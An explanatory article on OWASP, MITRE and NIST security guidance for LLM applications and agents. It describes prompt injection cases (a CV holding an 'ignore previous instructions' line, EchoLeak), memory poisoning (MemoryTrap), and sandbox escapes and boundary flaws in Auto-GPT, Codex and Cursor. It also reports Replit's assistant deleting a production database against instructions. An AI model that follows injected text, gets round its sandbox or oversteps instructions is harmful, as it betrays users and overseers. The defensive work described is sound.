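# Security guidance for LLM applications and AI agents from OWASP, MITRE and NIST, and why it goes out of date

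## LLM applications, agents and the kinds of security document

OWASP, MITRE and NIST publish much of the guidance that security teams consult when they build software on large language models (LLMs), the AI models that generate text. OWASP is an open volunteer community, MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and NIST is a US standards agency. Their documents describe what an attacker can do to such software and which safeguards its builders can put in place. Security teams already had similar guidance for websites and databases, but LLMs called for more because they don't reliably separate the instructions a program should carry out from the text it should only process, and older defences rely on that separation.

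### How an LLM application builds its context

An LLM application, such as a chatbot or a document search tool, is software in which an LLM is one component. The rest is ordinary code, which assembles the model's input for each call as a single sequence of text. This sequence has to fit into the context window, the maximum length the model can process at once. The model then continues the sequence.

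*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, gives the example of a financial assistant. The developer has written a system prompt, a standing instruction that the code places before all other text. Here it tells the model to be helpful and concise. A user asks for a company's net income in the first quarter of 2020. The code searches a store of documents for those that match the question, perhaps an announcement of the quarter's results, and pastes them in beside it. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The user then asks about "their operating cash flow", and the code has to include the earlier exchange too, because the user named the company only there. If the application can also call tools, which are functions or outside services such as a calculator, a database or a web search, the code adds their results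 to the same text.

When the model runs, its input may contain text from the developer, the user, the publisher of a web page and the operator of an outside service. Only the developer and the user are entitled to give the model instructions.

### Prompt injection and its cause

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions its developer did not intend. A user can type it in directly, or an attacker can put it in content the model reads, which is called indirect injection and does not require the attacker to use the application. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's tool that uses an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The tool includes the CV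 as material to assess, but the model may follow the hidden line as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the victim of indirect injection is often the application's own user, who may get a false summary, lose a search function or have private data sent to a stranger.

Vassilev and colleagues liken the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. David C, writing in December 2025, accepts the comparison but thinks it misleads people about the remedy. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so a programmer can send the user's text separately from the command (a parameterised query), and the engine will never run the text. An LLM has no equivalent safeguard, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far. David C concludes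 that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection can be.

The difficulty starts when an LLM converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) observes that a token gets the same embedding whether the developer or an attacker wrote it, with no label of its origin. At each position, later layers then compute a weighted sum over the tokens up to that point, both trusted and untrusted, and the decision to refuse a request or call a tool is computed from those sums.

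Pant and colleagues build a proof on this. Suppose that someone tries to tell from the model's internal numbers alone whether a piece of text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, and that both are equally likely. The lowest error rate that any method can reach is

P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two groups of representations differ. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, the best possible detector is still wrong 5% of the time. Training cannot close the gap with certainty either, because a finite set of examples cannot cover the endless ways of encoding one message. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence working only inside such a model can guarantee that its decisions depend on what untrusted text means and never on how someone has encoded it.

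This requirement is modest, because a model could meet it and still obey every injected instruction, as long as it obeyed all versions of the instruction alike. The proof shows that even this minimum can't be guaranteed, but it relies on an assumption. The raw embeddings of instructions and documents certainly overlap, since both use words like "the" and "write", while Pant and colleagues assume the overlap in the deeper layers. The proof also doesn't show how often attacks will succeed.

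*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models keep the two apart. Every model tested did poorly, and the usual remedies, careful prompts and extra training, either helped little or made the models less useful. Those models are now old. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changed the architecture by rotating the embeddings of data tokens, so that the same word is represented differently in data than in an instruction. Models trained this way separated instructions from data much better, with no loss of performance, and did better on prompt injection benchmarks. Researchers can evidently reduce the weakness, though nobody has removed it. Most developers use simpler measures, such as putting markers around a document or labelling it as untrusted. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*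 (2026) describes these as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

The remaining place to put a boundary is the code around the model. Pant and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply where a policy engine outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead. David C also favours safeguards in deterministic code, and passes on the rule that while an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools that the stranger should be allowed to use.

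### What an agent adds

An agent is an LLM-based system that plans steps and acts through tools, with some independence from its user. Underneath is a loop:

1. The code sends the model a context containing the task and a description of the available tools.
2. The model generates text. If the text names a tool and fills in its inputs, the code treats it as a request to use that tool.
3. The code runs the tool with whatever credentials the developer or user has supplied, such as a password or an access key.
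4. The code adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model produces a final answer or the code stops the loop.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox. At step 4, the code adds a stranger's email to the context, and the email contains an instruction to forward the user's messages to another address. On the next pass, the model may generate that request, and the code carries it out with the user's credentials. In a chatbot without tools, the same instruction could do little more than spoil an answer. Vassilev and colleagues describe this kind of theft and also a worm, an email that makes the agent send copies of it to everyone in the user's contact list. David C offers developers a practical estimate of the damage, which is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

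Many agents also have stored memory, where the code saves notes from one session and adds them to the context of later ones. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false or hostile note into that store. The attacker then no longer needs the original email or web page, because the agent's own code will keep adding the note to the context.

The software developer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for three things that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that Meta turned this into a rule. An agent may have two of the three on its own, but needs a human in the loop if it has all three. The inbox agent has all three. The test is quick to apply, but it covers only data theft,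 and an agent with no outside connection can still delete files. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against explicit instructions. No attacker was involved, but one could have used the same permissions to do the same damage.

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that pass messages, share memory or delegate tasks to each other. A coordinating agent might split a travel request between one agent that searches the web and another that makes bookings. Delegation gives authority to more agents, since the booking agent needs a means of payment. Whatever the search agent writes in its report enters the context of the agents that receive it. If the report repeats a sentence that an attacker planted on a hotel's web page, the sentence reaches the booking agent, which can spend money, even though that agent never opened the page.

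### The three bodies

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is an online community under a non-profit foundation that offers all its material free of charge (OWASP, 2025). Its work on LLMs began with a small group in May 2023. By early 2024, by its own count, more than 600 experts from over 18 countries had contributed. Volunteers do the research, and since November 2024 companies have been able to sponsor it.

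MITRE operates six federally funded research and development centres, each for a government sponsor, according to MITRE's *R&D Centers*. US law bars such centres from manufacturing products or competing directly with industry. NIST sponsors the cybersecurity centre, so MITRE and NIST are formally linked. Private firms also take part in MITRE's work on AI. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 of them, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike, in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*.

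Congress founded the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1901 to help American measurement catch up with that of Britain and Germany (NIST, 2009). It is now part of the Department of Commerce and is not a regulator. Some laws require federal agencies to follow its standards, but most other users adopt them voluntarily, according to IEEE's *Nist Standards*. NIST's attack taxonomy states explicitly that it creates neither a legal requirement nor a legal defence.

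OWASP cannot force anyone to follow its guidance either. Still, auditors and corporate buyers treat its lists as a baseline, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Respan sells tests against those lists, so it benefits when people take them seriously. But the claim is plausible, because a supplier who wants a contract has to answer the buyer's questionnaire, even if the guidance behind it is not legally binding.

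### Five kinds of document

The documents these bodies publish differ in form, and the form determines which decision a document can help with.

A ranked list of risks puts a few problems in order of importance, and readers use it to decide what to deal with first. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026 for developers, architects, security teams and the executives responsible for security.

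A knowledge base of attack techniques records the methods attackers use at each stage of an attack, along with cases of their use. MITRE's knowledge base, ATLAS, is based on real attacks and on demonstrations by red teams, specialists who attack a system to test it (MITRE, 2023). Analysts use it to decide which attacks to watch for, and red teams use it to decide which to try. It also helps with writing a threat model, a statement of what is worth protecting, from whom, and what the attacker can do. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or treat them as a formality, so it suggests using ATLAS for threat modelling.

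An attack taxonomy is more abstract. It defines terms and sorts attacks by their properties. Vassilev and colleagues based theirs largely on the research literature. It classifies each attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. People who design, evaluate or govern AI systems, or who write other standards, can use it to settle what terms mean. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately don't address how much risk an organisation should accept.

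A risk-management profile adapts a general method of managing risk to a particular technology or sector. In July 2024 NIST released a profile for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, accompanies the voluntary framework for AI risk that NIST issued in January 2023. It is meant for use across industries and pairs risks with suggested actions. Managers responsible for risk and compliance can use it to decide which risks the organisation will tolerate and what has to happen before a system goes live.

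A catalogue of controls lists safeguards that an organisation can put in place and check, such as limiting an account's permissions. The standard American example is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53. Its 492 pages cover threats from hostile attacks to natural disasters and human error. Engineers and system owners use it to select the safeguards a system must have, and auditors check that those safeguards are in place. NIST wrote this edition before LLM applications were common and has since revised it, adding and amending controls in August 2025. A limit on an account's permissions works the same way whether a person or an agent uses the account, but someone still has to work out which of the catalogue's many controls an agent needs.

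## The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

OWASP's list of LLM risks first appeared as version 0.5 in May 2023, and version 1.1 followed that October, according to Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*. The OWASP GenAI Security Project, the part of OWASP that works on generative AI, published the second edition, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* (2024), in November 2024 and the third and current edition in August 2026. Each edition ranks ten risks from LLM01, the most important, to LLM10.

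### The first two editions

Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition of the list. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, recalls that the risks it covered were still theoretical in 2023. People had only a general sense of how the models worked, and they thought careful developers could largely avoid prompt injection, as they could SQL injection. Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that this assumption proved false and that prompt injection now seems unavoidable.

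Insecure Output Handling ranked second in the 2023 list. It is a fairly traditional flaw in which other software uses a model's output without checking it. Several entries covered attacks on the model itself, in which an attacker poisons its training data, overloads it or steals it. Excessive Agency, OWASP's name for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, ranked only eighth.

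The 2025 edition broadened many of these entries, as Respan shows in a comparison of the three lists. Training Data Poisoning became Data and Model Poisoning, because attackers can also tamper with data at later stages. Model Denial of Service became Unbounded Consumption, which covers runaway costs as well as outages. It also absorbed the Model Theft entry. OWASP renamed Overreliance, which was about users trusting a model too much, to Misinformation and moved the focus to the model's output.

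OWASP also dropped Insecure Plugin Design as a separate entry and added two others, System Prompt Leakage and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. The second concerns retrieval. Many applications store each passage of a document as a list of numbers (a vector), then fetch the passages whose vectors are closest to that of the user's question. If several customers' documents are in the same store, one customer's search can return another's files.

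### The ten entries of 2026

Eight of the ten entries in the 2026 edition are in new positions. For entries that OWASP has renamed, the ranks for earlier years are those of the closest predecessor.

| 2026 | Entry | What it means | 2025 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential, regulated or proprietary data gets out through a channel nobody authorised | 2 | 6 |
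| 3 | Excessive Agency | A model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, so bad output can lead to damaging actions | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | Supply Chain | A model, dataset or software package from outside brings in a weakness, or is not what its supplier claims | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | Someone tampers with the data a model learns from or retrieves, or with the training process | 4 | 3 |
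| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | Weak limits on use let an attacker run up costs, disrupt the service or copy the model | 10 | 4 |
| 7 | Misinformation | False, incomplete or unsupported output is credible enough for a person or program to act on it | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | Someone extracts or reconstructs material that the application gives the model but does not show to users | 7 | none |
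| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in similarity search let someone reach, reconstruct or plant data | 8 | none |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it, and may run it as code | 5 | 2 |

The reshuffle is a nuisance for anyone who files audit findings or test results under OWASP's numbers. Respan points out that LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 and now means Unbounded Consumption, so a number without a year is ambiguous. It was also easy to pick up the wrong list for a while. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on a Taiwanese IT forum, found that on 12 August OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, although the new one was already elsewhere on the site.

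OWASP mostly fitted new attacks into existing entries because it thought thin new categories would fragment the list. Prompt Injection now includes instructions hidden in images or audio. Data and Model Poisoning includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) that removes a model's safety behaviour. Improper Output Handling fell to last place, but it now also covers programs that automatically load links in a model's answer. An attacker can exploit these programs by getting the model to write a link to the attacker's server with private data in the address. Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, thinks the entry dropped only because everything above it had become more urgent. The ranking is relative, and a team whose application passes model output to a web browser has as much reason to worry about this entry as it had in 2025.

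The entries also describe different parts of an attack. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) explains a diagram in OWASP's document that arranges them in three concentric rings. The outer ring contains the ways in, which are prompt injection, the supply chain and poisoning. The centre contains the final harms, which are sensitive information disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation. The other four entries lie between them and make an attack worse as it passes through. In the earlier example of the inbox agent, the stranger's hidden instruction is prompt injection, the agent's needless ability to send mail is excessive agency, and the loss of the user's messages is sensitive information disclosure. This single attack involves three entries, which makes incidents difficult to count.

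### How the votes and incidents combine

OWASP based the earlier rankings on practitioners' votes alone. For 2026 it also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and ReversingLabs. The project built classifiers to sort the records into categories, and 6,639 of the records (86%) had enough detail to classify. The vote counts for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. Wilson said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to give it real weight.

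The project leads deliberately kept the data's weight small so that "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of practitioners. They say a weight of one quarter can move an entry by about a tier when the vote and the incidents differ sharply.

A small example shows how far that goes. All the scores here are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the formula is the simplest one that fits the published weights:

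combined score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

| Risk | Vote | Incidents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 7.0 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 6.5 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 5.5 |
| D | 5 | 9 | 6.0 |

The order by vote alone would be A, B, C, D. Counting incidents moves D above C but not above B, because even an incident score of 10 would raise D's total only to 6.25. A stays first although it has the fewest incidents. A risk with a lower vote score overtakes another only if its lead in incident score is more than three times its deficit in vote score, so no number of incidents can make up a deficit of 3.4 points on this scale. If many risks have similar vote scores, though, the 25% weight on incidents can move one of them several places.

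Practitioners' opinions have also changed since 2025, so the changes in the ranking do not directly measure the effect of the incident data. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) attributes the biggest rise, Unbounded Consumption's move up four places, to voters taking the cost of running models more seriously. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, including repeated calls to the model and retries of failed steps. Limiting the number of requests does little to control this, so he recommends budgets for each user and session, and limits on an agent's steps.

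### Prompt injection and the "defense effect"

Prompt injection came first in the vote, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). Invicti goes further and concludes that the low count means the defences are working.

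This is probably partly true. Many companies filter inputs and limit what their models can do, and few people report an attack that failed. But security teams also work hard to prevent the disclosure of sensitive information, which came second in the vote and also ranks high on incidents, so effort alone evidently doesn't keep a risk out of the databases. Wilson himself says attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that defenders are winning. And Invicti describes injection through images, audio and video as mostly undefended, so strong defences can't explain a shortage of those attacks.

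The explanation also makes the ranking hard to disprove, because OWASP treats a small number of recorded injections as consistent with first place, and a large number would have supported it too. Testing the ranking properly would require figures on attempted attacks, or a comparison between companies with strong and weak defences, and public incident records seldom provide either.

Under-reporting is a plausible alternative. Vulnerability databases mainly list flaws in products that many customers use. A company that discovers an injection in its own internal assistant has little reason to add it to a public database and may prefer to keep quiet. These databases have also missed published flaws. Jericho (2015), in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)*, objected to a news story about a surge in SQL injection flaws because its figures came from CVE, a public catalogue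 of software flaws that does not promise to cover every disclosed flaw. Counts of prompt injections from such databases have the same problem. Some victims also won't know they were attacked. An employee who gets a false summary from a web page containing malicious instructions may take it for an ordinary mistake by the model and report it as misinformation, if at all.

The way incidents are sorted could also hide prompt injection. If a classifier gave each incident one category based on the harm done, it would file the attack on the inbox agent under Sensitive Information Disclosure, and the injection that started it would not be counted. This would happen even with a perfect classifier, and real classifiers also make mistakes, especially when a report describes what went wrong but not how. The 1,075 records that OWASP set aside for lack of detail might also include injections whose method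 was not reported.

A different design can avoid this. PyPI's *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset separate from OWASP's, records the method of attack in one field and allows several OWASP categories in another. Counting incidents by the first field would show how many began with an injection, whatever harm followed. If counting OWASP's records that way produced a much higher figure, there would be less for the defence effect to explain.

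Attackers may also not use prompt injection much yet, because stolen passwords and ordinary software flaws are easier. The published figures can't rule this out, but under-reporting and the choice of labels seem at least as likely as strong defences, and they would also help explain why misinformation ranks so high. None of this makes it unreasonable to rank prompt injection first. The better argument for that ranking is that an LLM has no reliable way to separate instructions from data, and an injection can lead to most of the other harms on the list. But a team should not take the low count as evidence that its own filters work.

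### Misinformation in the incident record

Voters, by contrast, ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in the incident data. This is the widest disagreement between the two rankings for any entry on the list, and the incident data helped move misinformation from ninth to seventh.

OWASP's explanation is that practitioners underestimate the harm a wrong answer can now do. A chatbot's wrong answer causes harm only if the user believes it, but in newer systems the output may call a tool, approve an action or become another agent's input before anyone reads it. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent report, which leads an engineer to spend three hours looking for the flaw. An agent that could change the live system might try to fix the imaginary flaw and break something that worked. This can happen without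 an attacker, and Eric notes that a made-up passage in a summary can do harm without any special permissions or tools.

But the voters may not have misjudged the risks. Many security specialists see their job as stopping attackers, and they may regard a model's mistake as a quality problem for someone else to fix if no attacker caused it. A database of AI harms would still include such mistakes. Patel similarly says that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents reflect what has caused harm. The choice of databases therefore has a large effect on the result. PyPI's dataset, for example, leaves out bias and fairness cases unless they also involve something like data theft or a compromised account. A similar rule for wrong answers would probably have pushed misinformation down OWASP's incident ranking.

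For an organisation that runs agents, the damage from a false statement matters more than how the error is classified. If the statement triggers a payment, the loss is the same whether an attacker planted it or the model made it up. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP recommends that applications base their output on authoritative, current sources and verify claims before acting on them. This also gives some protection against injected falsehoods, provided the check does not rely on text the attacker controls.

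### From System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure

In the 2025 edition, OWASP warned that users could extract the system prompt. In 2026 it widened the entry to cover everything an application puts into the model's context without showing it to the user. Besides the system prompt, this includes retrieved policy documents, tool descriptions and workflow rules.

Suppose a shop's chatbot can issue refunds. Its context contains a description of the refund tool and a retrieved policy that exempts refunds below $50 from approval. A customer who gets the model to repeat both now knows which tool to target and how large a refund to request without needing approval. The leak has done no harm yet, but it has made a prompt injection easier to write. According to Invicti, OWASP views the risk as one that makes other attacks worse. The severity ranges from informative to critical, where a leak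 helps an attacker run code or steal data on a large scale. If the hidden text contains a password, the leak is a serious disclosure in itself.

OWASP tells developers to assume that attackers will discover the hidden context. The context therefore should not contain credentials, and a rule in it cannot be the only thing that stops a forbidden action. In the shop's case, the payment system should itself check the amount and whether the customer is owed a refund. The customer could then read the whole policy without gaining anything. This is more durable than telling the model to keep its instructions secret, because prompt injection can override that instruction like any other.

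### Excessive Agency and the fooled model

Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third, and here the vote and the incident data agreed. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that the rise reflects how companies use LLMs. Most early applications were chat windows or tools that performed a single step, but by 2026 agents with memory, file access and several tools had become the norm. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity supports the project, said in the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) that the agreement between the vote and the data shows companies where to start.

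OWASP traces the problem to three causes, which Respan illustrates. The first is excessive functionality, such as an email extension that can send messages when it only needs to read them. The second is excessive permissions, such as a tool meant only for reading a database that connects through an account that can also change and delete records. The third is excessive autonomy, where the agent carries out an important action without anyone having to confirm it. The entry applies whatever made the model misbehave, so it covers both an attacker's instruction and an accident, such as when Replit's assistant deleted the production database. For models that act through tools and remember earlier sessions, OWASP also refers readers to its separate list for agentic applications.

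Developers should give the model fewer tools, with narrower functions and permissions. For privileged actions, Respan describes a policy engine that checks the request again when the action is executed. David C and Pant and colleagues also favour safeguards outside the model.

OWASP applies the same thinking to the whole list. The project leads write, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled", and advise developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and access software, thinks this is a change of mind, because he reads the previous edition as still offering some hope that a model could resist. He would now spend less on hardening the model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can reach.

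The project leads say this approach runs through all ten entries, but it helps more with some than with others. Eric reviewed the recommended safeguards and found that in six entries they were mainly minimal permissions, authorisation outside the model and checks on output at the point of use. The exceptions were Supply Chain, Data and Model Poisoning, Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation. Tight permissions won't reveal a hidden trigger in a downloaded model, for instance. That takes checks on where the model came from and whether anyone has altered it. Permissions also do little to help a reader who believes a false summary.

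### The dispute over restricting agents

Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software firm Lumenize, is sceptical about the high rank of Excessive Agency. He told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", as long as it is directed at the right thing. He argues that a system can repair its own security flaws only if the AI has enough agency to do so, and he says restricting that agency leaves the organisation with a less capable and less secure system.

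Maccherone accepts the advice to contain damage in principle, but he expects security teams to misread it as a call for more approval steps and policy checks. Reviewers can inspect traditional software before release because its behaviour stays the same, but an agent generates its behaviour anew on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would instead focus on feedback that helps a system detect failures quickly, find their causes and adapt. This would make agent security more like the work of engineers who keep large online services running.

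Hayes argues the opposite in the same article. Any model may be fooled, but permissions limit what it can do afterwards, and they can be deterministic even though the model is not. An agent's credentials should reach only what it strictly needs, expire quickly and be easy to revoke. If a fooled agent can reach one record and not the whole database, Hayes says, the result is a minor event instead of a breach.

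This answers much of Maccherone's point about unpredictable behaviour. A database blocks deletions from a read-only account whatever led the agent to request them, so nobody has to predict the agent's reasoning. Feedback, by contrast, comes after the first failure, which is too late if the agent has already sent private data to a stranger. Self-repair adds another risk, because an attacker may trick the agent into rewriting its own safeguards.

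One limit of permissions supports Maccherone's argument. They can stop a booking agent from spending more than $500, but not from paying a fake hotel. Quick detection and correction may be the best defence available against harmful actions that an agent's permissions allow.

The two positions are also closer than they sound, since OWASP objects only to more agency than the task requires. An agent whose task is to patch software can have permission to patch it. Permissions are harder to choose for an agent with an open-ended task, because the developer may not know what the agent will have to do.

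## The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

In December 2025 OWASP published a second list of ten risks, this one for agents. Its LLM list already included Excessive Agency. But Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, who led the work, explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) that within a year chatbots had become agents that plan, act and coordinate, and that the project needed to cover agents' risks in more depth.

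In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the software security company Cycode explains that the LLM list treats the model as a component that receives input and produces output, while the agentic list treats it as an actor with tools, memory and delegated authority. If a model writes a harmful database command, someone using the LLM list would check whether the surrounding program inspects the output before running it. Someone using the agentic list would also examine how the agent came to pursue the goal behind the command, whose credentials it used and which other agents will act on the result.

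The new list also comes with a principle OWASP calls least agency. Aikido, another security company, summarises it as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than limiting permissions, because two agents with the same permissions can differ in how much they do before a person looks at the result.

### From a threat taxonomy to ten entries

The list builds on two earlier OWASP documents. *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, a taxonomy published in February 2025, catalogues what can go wrong with an agent. A guide to threat modelling for multi-agent systems followed later that year and helps a team work out which of those threats apply to its design. Neither document shows a team where to start. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) presents the Top 10 as a guide to where to start, with examples and safeguards for each risk. OWASP revised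 the taxonomy to match the Top 10 when it published the list.

Sotiropoulos says the selection combined real incidents with expert opinion. The launch announcement calls all ten entries "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters", but it names incidents for only six. It describes the other four (Identity and Privilege Abuse, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, Cascading Failures and Human-Agent Trust Exploitation) only in general terms.

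Some entry names changed between the draft and the final version, and the old ones are still used. OWASP's (2025) own press release calls the first entry Agent Behavior Hijacking. The table gives the final names and, for each, the entry closest in subject from the 2026 LLM list.

| Code | Entry | Closest entry in the LLM list |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Prompt Injection |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Excessive Agency |
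| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Excessive Agency |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Supply Chain |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution (RCE) | Improper Output Handling |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | Partial overlap with several |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | None |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | None |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Misinformation |
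| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | None, though Excessive Agency covers some of the same incidents |

### Goals, tools and credentials (ASI01 to ASI03)

In Agent Goal Hijack, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, and the agent pursues the attacker's goal instead of the user's. OWASP's example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In the variant that Sotiropoulos describes, an attacker sends an email containing a hidden request to reply with the full conversation and earlier attachments. When the victim later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot collects these and sends them out using the victim's permissions. The victim doesn't have to click on anything in the email. OWASP recommends filtering inputs and limiting privileges. Limiting privileges matters more because no filter reliably catches every injection.

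Tool Misuse and Exploitation covers agents using legitimate tools in harmful ways. Sotiropoulos describes a scenario in which a tool accepts commands in ordinary language, such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old, so it deletes them and emails the summary, with the affected data, to an outside address. The agent has permission for every step. Infosecurity Magazine's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security* observes that many of the most damaging cases are of this kind. The main safeguards are narrow tools and approval for each risky action. Here, a tool that accepted only a cut-off date, and checked it in code, would leave the agent much less room to misjudge what is old.

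Identity and Privilege Abuse happens when an agent has more authority than anyone meant to give it. Suppose a coding assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a service that stores software projects. When it hands a task to a coordinating agent with fewer privileges, it includes the token in the context. An attacker who can send requests to the coordinating agent can then get it to make a private project public. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. OWASP recommends tying each token to one workflow and checking authorisation continuously, so that a leaked token is useless elsewhere.

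### Outside components and code (ASI04 and ASI05)

Like ordinary software, an agent depends on outside components, but it may load tools, prompts and even other agents while it is running. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that links models and agents to tools and data. Help Net Security describes postmark-mcp, the first malicious MCP server that researchers found in the wild. Its publisher released fifteen clean versions of the package before adding one line of code that stole data.

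In March 2026 attackers also put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models. The backdoored versions got nearly 47,000 downloads in the three hours they were available. OWASP recommends signed lists of components, pinned version numbers and isolation for outside tools. Pinning would have protected a team already using a clean version of LiteLLM, but checking the publisher's identity would not have helped, because the attackers had stolen the project's publishing token.

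Unexpected Code Execution (RCE) covers agents that write or run unsafe code. RCE stands for remote code execution, where an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine. Researchers at Positive Security demonstrated this on Auto-GPT, an early agent. They had it browse a web page containing instructions to download and run a script, which it did. Auto-GPT was running in a container, which is meant to isolate a program from the rest of the computer, but the script exploited configuration mistakes to escape.

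The usual defence is a sandbox, a restricted environment for running code, sometimes with a list of commands that need no approval. Both can fail if the agent can influence them. Help Net Security reports a flaw in OpenAI's Codex in which the agent's output could redefine the boundary of its sandbox. In the coding tool Cursor, an attacker could tamper with the environment so that a harmless, pre-approved command ran malicious code. The approval list made the attack easier because nobody had to confirm the command. A sandbox needs a boundary set by code that the agent can't change.

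### Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06)

Memory and Context Poisoning covers false content planted in saved notes, summaries and retrieved documents. Sotiropoulos cites an attack on Google's Gemini in which crafted text entered the assistant's long-term memory. Weeks later, Gemini was still giving wrong answers and acting under the attacker's influence.

This entry has partial counterparts in the LLM list. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* relates it to prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. The entry adds persistence across sessions, users and agents. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* explains that OWASP separates it from prompt injection because the defences differ. An ordinary injection takes effect in the session where the model reads it, so a developer can contain it by checking what happens in that session. A poisoned memory may have no effect until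 a later task, when the page or email that caused it is no longer in view.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a detailed case called MemoryTrap, which researchers at Cisco found in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code:

1. A developer copies a software project that contains a malicious dependency, an outside package that the project needs.
2. Claude Code notices that packages are missing and offers to install them, as a helpful assistant should.
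3. The developer approves, and the malicious code runs.
4. The code writes to the agent's memory and to its global hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in the agent's work.
5. Claude Code loads the memory into its system prompt, so the attacker's text becomes part of its most trusted instructions, in every project and even after a restart.

Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, so they no longer appear among the instructions the model trusts most. This doesn't help the agent tell which memories are true, and it may still follow a poisoned note that it reads elsewhere in its context.

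Companies have already used the technique for marketing, planting text to bias an assistant's later recommendations. Roval AI's *Agent memory poisoning* reports that Microsoft's security researchers documented 50 attempts involving 31 companies in 60 days. Vectorize cites academic attacks that succeeded in 80% to over 99% of cases, though such figures depend on how the researchers set up the agent and what access they gave the attacker.

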